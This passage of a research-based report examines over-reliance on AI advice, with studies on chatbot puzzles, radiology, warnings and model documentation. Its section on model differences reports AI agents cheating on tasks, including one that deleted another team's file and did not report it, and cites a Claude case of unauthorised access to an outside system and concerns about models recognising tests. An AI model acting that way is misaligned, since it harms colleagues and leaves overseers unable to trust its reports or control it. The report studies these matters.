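The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Such puzzles are a good test of over-reliance because anyone can check the chatbot's answer within seconds.

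In the first experiment, two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77.0% with access and 65.3% without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

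### What payment changed

If people accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth their while, then paying them to be right should help. Both research teams tried this.

Shaw and Nave ran a further experiment with 450 people. Some received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learnt straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, those without payment and feedback rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones. Those with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones. The signal detection measure *d′*, which shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.3 in the first group and about 1.2 in the second, so the chatbot users with payment and feedback were better at judging its answers and not simply more sceptical.

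Even so, the paid participants still followed most of the wrong answers. They could check each answer and had a reason to, and the feedback gave them many chances to notice that the chatbot was unreliable. This is the closest that either set of experiments comes to testing people who know a system's limits. Because payment and feedback always came together, Shaw and Nave cannot say which of them caused the improvement. The improvement also may not carry over to a workplace, since few jobs reveal every mistake within seconds.

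Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants no feedback but paid them ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. With payment, participants consulted the chatbot somewhat less, in one experiment on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy with the chatbot rose in all three experiments that included payment, but only from 7–11% to 14–17%. Their confidence hardly changed. The share of questions they declined rose to at most 8%, while paid participants without the chatbot declined 21–41%.

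Over-relying on the chatbot was expensive on the scale of the experiment. In the version that repeated the payment rule before every question, participants with the chatbot answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Over six questions, this works out at an average loss of 36 cents, compared with three cents for those without the chatbot. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence. The ten cents at stake on each question is a small sum, though, and a professional who could lose a licence might react differently. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger or reputational stakes would do more to reduce over-reliance.

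### Shared responsibility and full workloads

When a person must approve a system's proposals, the reviewer may assume that the provider tested the system thoroughly, while the provider may assume that the reviewer will catch any remaining errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, Sánchez (2026) writes that an identified clinician is accountable for an unaided judgement, whereas accountability for a decision made with algorithmic support is spread across developers, deployers and users.

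There is less direct evidence that this spreading of responsibility causes over-reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also occurs in teams, so adding a second reviewer may achieve little, particularly if the second knows what the first decided. The AI Act's rule that two people must *separately* confirm a biometric match therefore makes good sense.

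Workload is a more familiar explanation. A backlog makes each minute of checking harder to spare, which raises *t* in the reviewer's calculation, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had competing tasks. But time pressure does not always increase over-reliance. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, but participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without the limit, which is no reliable difference. Perhaps the rate was already too high to rise much. Participants also had only one task at a time, whereas staff on a busy ward have other tasks competing for their attention.

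A heavy workload can also push people towards under-reliance, because it takes effort to compare a system's advice with one's own view and to decide whether to trust it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), on systems that sometimes withhold their advice, cites earlier research in which people took less advice from algorithms when it was harder to process. It argues that for users who consider themselves experts, part of the burden comes from having to judge repeatedly whether the system deserves trust. An overstretched specialist might approve everything the system suggests or stop consulting it.

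### Where people relied little, or too little

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people tend to give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, though moving halfway would make them more accurate. They therefore find their own participants' deference striking.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In the time-pressure experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between puzzles where it was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong, so they avoided its errors but also missed out on its help. They trusted AI less than the frequent users did but scored no higher on a short intelligence test.

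Knowledge of the subject can protect people in some settings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately far off. Advanced residents recommended the right next step in 90.7% of cases with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one. For early-stage residents, the figure fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The early-stage residents had less confidence in the misleading estimates than in the sound ones, with a median of 3 out of 5 compared with 4, but many acted on them anyway.

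This seems to conflict with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most experienced readers were often misled. Each group had only ten residents, so chance may have played a part. The format may also matter, because the residents read written descriptions that already set out the findings, so the AI could not draw their eyes away from a tumour. An expert who has all the evidence in front of her can see that a 10% risk estimate doesn't fit it, but she can't if the system's all-clear stops her from looking for that evidence.

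Some professionals use AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Physicians would have done much better by adopting the model's answers, although some may have asked it the wrong questions instead of rejecting good answers. The same review includes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so physicians can rely on AI too much as well as too little.

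*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT-4 during course quizzes in autumn 2023. Reliance was low overall, and many students could not use the chatbot effectively. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 34 never did. Students whose first attempts failed often did not change their approach. However, ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and students today are far more used to it.

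In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent field study, a randomised trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Some patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If specialists had copied these reports, their notes should have looked different from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

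The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it reveals little about how the specialists would handle a wrong report. The researchers planted no errors, and the reports openly contradicted the specialists' notes in only 2.8–5.7% of cases. If a chatbot mostly writes what the doctor would have written anyway, a doctor who defers to it will write similar notes to one who judges independently. The specialists also examined each patient after spending about 15 seconds on the report, so they gathered their own evidence in every case. The reviewer in the benefits office would have to spend three minutes on the file to gather independent evidence.

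Sánchez concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI in medicine comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, while large randomised trials show benefits in detection tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. If the radiologists had often accepted false all-clears from the AI, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over-reliance may still have delayed diagnosis for some of these women, since the overall figures do not show how often a radiologist would have spotted a cancer that the AI missed.

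## Establishing the system's limits and writing them down for users

The reviewer in the benefits office would do better if she knew which of her 200 weekly drafts were most likely to be wrong. The provider seems the obvious source of this information because it built and tested the system, but how much it can know depends heavily on the kind of system it sells.

### One purpose or any purpose

The maker of the head-scan software knows what its product is for. It can collect scans from several hospitals, ask specialists to mark the bleeds, and count how many the software misses. It can then repeat the count for children, older scanners, and patients who moved during the scan.

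The main difficulty is finding enough cases. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, the provider can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, since

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 300 cases with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is under 1%, but only for the mix of cases in the test. To make the same claim separately for 20 kinds of scan, the provider needs 6,000 cases, 300 of each kind, and the rare kinds may take years to collect.

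A figure measured in one place can also be wrong in another, so a user who knows it may still misjudge the system. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). It raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

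A general-purpose model is much harder to measure because nobody can list all its uses. People ask the same chatbot about food-aid rules, a rash and a clause in a lease. The provider cannot test uses it has not thought of, and success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and would have needed to develop harder ones. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

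A provider can establish a system's limits more easily by narrowing the product. Nava built its Los Angeles chatbot for caseworkers, so it can list benefit questions, sort them by type and count the chatbot's errors on each type. The company that trained the underlying model has no such list, and could not have one for every business that builds on the model.

### Two models with the same name on the box

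Experience with one model is also a poor guide to another, even from the same company. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, behave in safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly, or does something it shouldn't to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

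Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An office that was happy with Neon and then switched to Flash would have learnt almost nothing useful about Flash from its experience. Some difference is to be expected between generations of model, but Faisal also reports rates from 8.0% to 19.5% within the Gemini 4 family, and rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Small gaps between these rates mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap of 55 percentage points between Neon and Flash is too large to dismiss for that reason.

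A good result on one hazard also doesn't predict a good result on another. In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. A statement to users therefore has to name the version and the behaviour, because a general one about "our models" or "safety" is almost useless to them. Even then, the rates are for Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and an agent that sorts invoices may cheat more or less often.

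### What providers do not know about their own models

The company that trained a model has far more data about it than any outside tester, but its knowledge still has large gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, but acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Documentation based on tests is less reliable if a model can tell when someone is testing it, because its behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

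METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

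A provider may know much more about how often its model gives wrong answers about travel costs than about whether it is catastrophically misaligned. Still, the review sets a limit on what any provider of such a model can honestly write. It can report that "we found no instance of this in 5,000 test runs", but it usually can't justify the stronger claim that "the model does not do this". A company can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside system. A first search of test records missed the case, and a later search found it.

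### How users fill the gaps

Users try a few questions and infer from the answers how the model will do on everything else, without waiting for the provider to finish measuring it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this inference the "human generalization function". They collected about 19,000 examples of it across 79 tasks from standard tests of language models. Participants saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and judged whether it would get another one right. Their judgements were regular enough for software to predict.

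Models' abilities do not follow the same patterns as people's. A person who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add up a restaurant bill, so we infer the easy skill from the hard one. Vafa and colleagues compared models on the questions people would choose to use them for, and found that a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one when mistakes had serious consequences.

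An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 questions, an old model gets 60 right. Its failures are so obvious that people use it for only 20 questions of a kind it handles well, and it gets 19 of them right. A new model gets 90 of the 100 right. People are impressed by its successes and use it for 80 questions, and it gets 70 of those right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses ten, users score 19 − 10 = 9 points with the old model and 70 − 100 = −30 with the new one. The new model is better at the subject by any ordinary measure, but its users do worse because its errors fall where they have stopped expecting them.

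The models in that experiment, which included GPT-4, are long out of date, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience. Later work suggests the habit persists. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on one that is hard for humans, as strong evidence about its overall performance. This can also lead people to rely on AI too little. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, potential users lost trust after answers that seemed less like what a person would say, even though these answers were no more informative about the chatbot's quality.

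If a provider writes nothing about a system's limits, users assume the system has the limits they would expect of a clever colleague.

### Turning a test result into a usable sentence

Suppose the manual for the head-scan software includes the warning "Performance may vary with image quality and patient characteristics." This is true and legally unobjectionable, but reading it would not change how a radiologist handles the next scan.

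The provider's first job is to choose facts that would lead a user to handle some cases differently. The number of training images and the name of the model's architecture would not. Both may belong in the full technical file, but not on the page that a radiologist reads before her shift. Article 13 of the AI Act has its own list of what the instructions for use must include.

Asking users what they want to know helps only up to a point. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with clinicians, patients, students and others. Of the 29 people at the first, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, though 25 rated it as important or very important. Unprompted, they most often asked about the provenance of sources, disclosure that AI was in use and the nature of the data. In the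 end, 84% considered human review of automated decisions critical. These are reasonable demands from people deciding whether to accept a system, but meeting them would not tell a radiologist which scans to check twice. The panel was small and self-selected, but its priorities suggest that people need different information to decide whether to accept a system than to use it correctly.

Next, the provider needs to describe the conditions under which the system fails so that users can recognise them before acting on the output. For example, a radiologist can see "streaks across the image because the patient moved", whereas "poor image quality" is too vague. To find these conditions, the provider can sort the software's errors and look for what they have in common. It should then confirm each suspected condition on fresh cases, because if it tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold,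 one will, on average, look significant by chance.

Then comes the error rate for the user's own kind of case. Imagine that the software missed 31 of 780 bleeds (4%) on still scans and 14 of 62 (23%) on scans with movement. A radiologist looking at a "no bleed" result has a slightly different question, which is how often such a result is wrong. The answer depends on how common bleeds are. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, and the software correctly clears 95% of the scans without one, the figures come out like this:

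| Per 1,000 scans | Patient lay still | Patient moved |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 100 |
| Bleeds the software misses | 4 | 23 |
| All "no bleed" results | 859 | 878 |
| Wrong "no bleed" results | 1 in 215 | 1 in 38 |

Counts of this kind are easier to use than percentages. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians the results of diagnostic tests and asked how likely the disease was. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when they were given probabilities and 46% when they were given counts of patients.

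The difference between the two columns is large enough to change what a sensible person does. In the benefits office, with one error in 200, a three-minute check that caught 90% of errors was worthwhile only if a missed error caused more than 11 hours of work. With one in 38, that threshold drops to about two hours. The provider should also state how uncertain its figure is. The test included only 62 bleeds, so the true miss rate for scans with movement could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 34%, which means between 1 in 62 and 1 in 26 of the results in question could be wrong. Even the lowest of these rates is much higher than the rate for still scans, so the advice stays the same.

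The advice is the part that manuals most often leave vague, as in "exercise caution." An instruction should name something the user can do in the time she has. If the system tends to draw her attention away from the evidence, the instruction should also put the steps in the right order. The provider has to date the statement and name the version, the test sites and anything important that it did not test. When it updates the software, it must measure again or withdraw the figure.

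The vague sentence might then become:

> If the scan shows streaks because the patient moved, you should read the whole scan before opening the software's result, and you should not treat "no bleed" as reassurance. Where one scan in ten shows a bleed, about 1 in 38 "no bleed" results is wrong on scans with streaks, compared with 1 in 215 on scans without them. We tested version 4.2 in March 2026 on scans of adults from six hospitals. We have not tested it on children.

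This is five times as long as some manuals allow, and thirty such limits would not fit on one page. The provider has to rank them, probably by how often each condition occurs multiplied by the harm from the extra errors it causes. A rare condition with a terrible outcome may still belong near the top.

The same method works for an LLM used for a specific task. A provider could tell SNAP caseworkers that the chatbot is less reliable when the answer depends on the client's age or disability status, give the error rate for those questions, and point to the page of the policy manual that answers them. For a general-purpose chatbot, an honest provider could report only the tasks it tested and the results, and say that it doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is on other tasks.

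### Few people open the manual

Documenting a system's limits doesn't help users who never read the documentation. In *Life Is Too Short to RTFM*, Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016) surveyed 170 people over seven years about everyday products and followed another 15 through diaries and interviews. Most did not read the manuals. Younger and more educated people were less likely to read them, so skilled professionals may not be an exception.

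People read software terms even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

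A shopper gains little from reading licence terms that she cannot negotiate, but a radiologist may gain a good deal from reading a warning about movement in the instructions for use. A hospital can also require its staff to read the instructions and check that they did. These rates are therefore better evidence about the person at home with a rash than about an overseer with a duty to read. Still, they suggest that nobody should assume users have read the instructions without evidence that they did.

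Providers' documentation often leaves out a model's limitations and evaluation results, which gives users another reason not to read it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short standard document describing a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups and conditions. The format caught on, but developers often left sections blank. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

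The largest companies write far more than a model card, but mainly for regulators and safety researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, on whether it could speed up AI development, and on the safeguards. Regulators and safety researchers need this information, but the document isn't meant for a caseworker who wants to know whether the model gets medical deductions right. It is even less suited to patients, whose idea of enough transparency rarely matches a model card, according to Bjelogrlic and colleagues.

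### The case against making companies disclose

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider think findings like these discredit the whole approach. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws forcing one party to inform another are among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. Such a law works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it well, and the people who receive it read it, understand it and use it in a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider find failures at all three stages.

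Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure is popular for political reasons. It costs the state almost nothing and offends neither supporters nor opponents of regulation, so legislators turn to it after every scandal. People then have to divide the same few minutes of attention among more disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that a disclosure duty can do harm by taking the place of a rule that would have protected people. In the case of AI, a provider might document a dangerous weakness when it should have fixed it.

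They also reject the usual answer of simplifying disclosures, arguing that complicated choices stay complicated however short the form is. Ben-Shahar and Chilton later tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Rewriting a privacy notice to follow best practice, or turning it into something like a warning label, had little or no effect on what people understood or how much personal information they were willing to share.

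One reply is that disclosure can protect people who never read it, so the law shouldn't be judged by the number of readers. Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) distinguishes disclosures that help consumers choose among existing products from disclosures that push sellers to improve the products. A company that must publish the miss rate for scans with movement has a reason to lower it, even if only competitors and a few buyers read the figure.

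The best-known example supporting this view turned out to be weak. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the effect did not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades.

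The reply is stronger for AI at work than for restaurants or software licences, because the first reader is often a professional buyer. Bakos and colleagues found that too few shoppers read software licences for an informed minority to keep sellers honest. But a hospital chooses a system for hundreds of clinicians at once. If one physicist on the purchasing team reads the figures on movement and rejects the product, that decision protects every patient there. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly answer that this protects patients from buying mistakes, but the radiologist on the night shift still doesn't know about the streaks. They are right on this point if the question is whether *users* understand a system.

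In December 2023, the US federal health-IT office issued a rule, known as HTI-1, that set conditions for companies that want their electronic health records certified. Since January 2025, a certified company that supplies a predictive tool as part of its records system has had to provide plain-language information on 31 points, including the tool's purpose, its known limitations, the situations and patients for which users should not apply it, how well it performed and how often the company updates it. Companies can mark some points, such as external testing, as unavailable. The information must be open to "a limited set of identified users", so the rule is aimed mainly at the hospital staff who select and monitor tools, and a nurse who sees a sepsis alert may have no access to the information.

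In December 2025 the same office proposed dropping these "model card" requirements, along with more than half of its certification criteria, to reduce the burden on developers. The proposal, part of a deregulation package called HTI-5, was open for public comment until 27 February 2026. It did not change the rule, because withdrawing the requirements takes a final rule. Epic's sepsis figures suggest that hospitals have good reason to ask whether a vendor has tested a tool on patients like their own. Dropping the requirements would save companies some work, but hospitals would then have to negotiate for that information.

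### Descriptions of where a system fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence comes mostly from long documents about contracts, loans and treatments, so it is less useful for judging whether a sentence or two on a system's weak spots would help someone who reads it while doing the task. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer with short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases.

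The descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of person and AI by helping people identify the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. The second effect is the more important one, and a provider cannot get it by frightening users. A description of where the system fails also implies where it doesn't, so it can lead people to rely on the system less in some cases and more in others.

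Blanchard and colleagues single out this result in their review as promising, while general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. They explain that a user can doubt an answer either because something in it looks odd or because she knows that answers of this kind are often wrong, and only the second helps with a fluent answer that contains no visible flaw. They also note that no study they reviewed has compared content categories within one experiment, for example by giving the same people both error-prone and safe topics. For chatbots, it is therefore still an assumption that people check answers more when they know the category is error-prone.

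There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Cabrera and colleagues could describe each AI's weak spots because it had one narrow task and they could measure its performance on each group of cases. Nobody can do that for everything a general-purpose model might do. Participants also got only a few descriptions, and got them as part of the task. A user is in a much worse position if she has to find the same sentence on page 40 of a manual, months before she sees the scan with the streaks.

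## Warnings, sources and checks shown during use

A warning about head scans with streaks is most useful while the radiologist is viewing such a scan. The provider can show it then, because it designs the interface as well as the manual. It can also add notices, coloured marks, links or extra steps to the system's answers. The radiologist can read a notice in a second, but if she has to work out her own answer before seeing the system's, she may take as long as she would have without the system.

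Some of these additions look the same beside every answer, so they give the user no information about which answers are wrong. Such a notice may make her more inclined to reject answers in general (a lower *c*, in the terms of signal detection theory). It can improve her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (*d′*) only if it gets her to examine them more closely.

### The standing notice

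Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Adding one costs the company almost nothing and requires no knowledge of where the system fails. In Blanchard and colleagues' June 2026 review of 18 studies, such notices had weaker effects than cues about where a system tends to fail, although the evidence for those cues is thin.

The review gives some reasons for pessimism about these notices. The company that posts the notice also advertises the product, and calling it reliable can undo the doubt the notice was meant to raise. People who become more sceptical of AI may also not apply that scepticism to a particular answer. In one of the 18 studies, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general without making them less susceptible to specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Blanchard and colleagues also doubt that a notice gives a company much legal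 protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the standard wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each fitting two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students received feedback attributed to ChatGPT supporting the other, with or without the warning. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

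The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have had a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also took only about half as much of the advice as people typically take in such experiments, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already about as low as it could go. Both diagnoses were also defensible, so there was no clear error to catch. The trial is decent evidence that the notice has no effect on sceptics, but only weak evidence about its effect on people who believe what a chatbot tells them.

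A provider could try a more forceful message. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments with 131 people, who sorted geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Participants first did the task alone, then in a later session with advice from a simulated AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Everyone was told beforehand that the AI made some errors, but one group was also told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

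The instruction made almost no difference. When the AI was wrong, participants who received the instruction gave the same answer as the AI in 44.2% of cases, compared with 46.0% in the other group. When the AI was right, the rates were 85.1% and 85.9%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.2 for both groups. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit, and Peters and Scharlau could not explain why.

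Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their reported trust fell and stayed low after the advice improved. But their performance with the advice returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they went back to using it much as before. A provider who surveys users after adding a warning could therefore find that they trust the system less and wrongly conclude that they are using it more carefully.

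Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants looked at images of cells in two colours and decided from the predominant colour whether a patient had a fictitious disease. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was always wrong on ten of them, all of one type. In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those ten images. Students who had read that 80% were correct made errors on 20%, and students given neither figure made errors on 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The warning did not noticeably increase errors on the images where the AI was right.

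The students who were given no figure later estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, so ignorance of the rate can't explain why they followed the AI more often. Perhaps the sentence about wrong recommendations mainly reminded the others to keep looking.

A general warning that AI can err also reduced errors in the second experiment, from 24–35% to 15–19%, depending on the type of mistake the AI made. But when Vicente and Matute repeated this in a third experiment, warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical images and unwarned participants on 35%, which is not a reliable difference. People who did the task without the AI made errors on only 4%, so the warning prevented very few of the errors that the AI had caused.

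### The same notice in two tasks

Bo and colleagues compared a notice with two designs that were more demanding. Each of their 400 participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two questions about how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a photo of a jar. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the LSAT questions, the researchers made the advice correct half the time.

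One group saw the plain advice. For a second group, each piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw advice that only implied the answer, either by arguing for an option without naming it or by setting out a calculation without the last step.

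The table covers the LSAT answers where the advice contradicted the participant's first choice. Its last column gives *d′*, calculated from the two rates.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 0.5 |

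All three additions led participants to reject more of the wrong advice. With highlighting and implicit answers, they also followed less of the right advice, though these drops were small enough to be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants were 1.17 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice when it came without additions, and 1.62 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer. The disclaimer version was also the only one in which their confidence rose less after they followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice.

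Despite these gains, final scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, participants went from 36.0% correct before the advice to 46.1% after it. If they had always picked the better of their own answer and GPT-4o's, they would have reached 62.1%.

In the jar task, none of the three additions improved appropriate reliance. One possible reason is that a reminder to check is more useful for an LSAT question, which contains everything a reader needs to find the flaw in a bad argument, than for a jar in which some beans are hidden behind others. This explanation is speculative, and it fits badly with the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, where participants could easily see the right answer and the warning still didn't help while the AI was on.

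Participants saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded ("alarm fatigue"), and they expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users. The reviewer in the benefits office would see the same warning 40 times a day.

### Marking the doubtful words

Unlike a standing notice, highlighting varies with the answer, so it could show users which parts to check. An LLM produces text in units called tokens, usually a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each. Bo and colleagues coloured a token pale pink if its probability was below about 61% (a logarithm of −0.5) and a stronger red if it was below about 37% (a logarithm of −1).

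The method's weakness is that it measures uncertainty about wording. Suppose a chatbot tells a caseworker that "clients aged 50 or over" can claim a deduction, when the correct age is 60. The model may assign a high probability to the wrong age but a low probability to "clients", because "applicants" would also have fit. The caseworker would then see "clients" marked but not the wrong age.

Participants saw an explanation of the colours on every page but did not know how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and thought it did less for their confidence. In the jar task, they adopted good advice in full 30% of the time with highlighting, compared with 47% without it. Highlighting therefore seems to have made them doubt the whole answer. But Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced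 over-reliance when people searched for information, so it may work better where users can look up a marked fact. A model can also express uncertainty in words, which raises separate problems.

### Sources beside the answer

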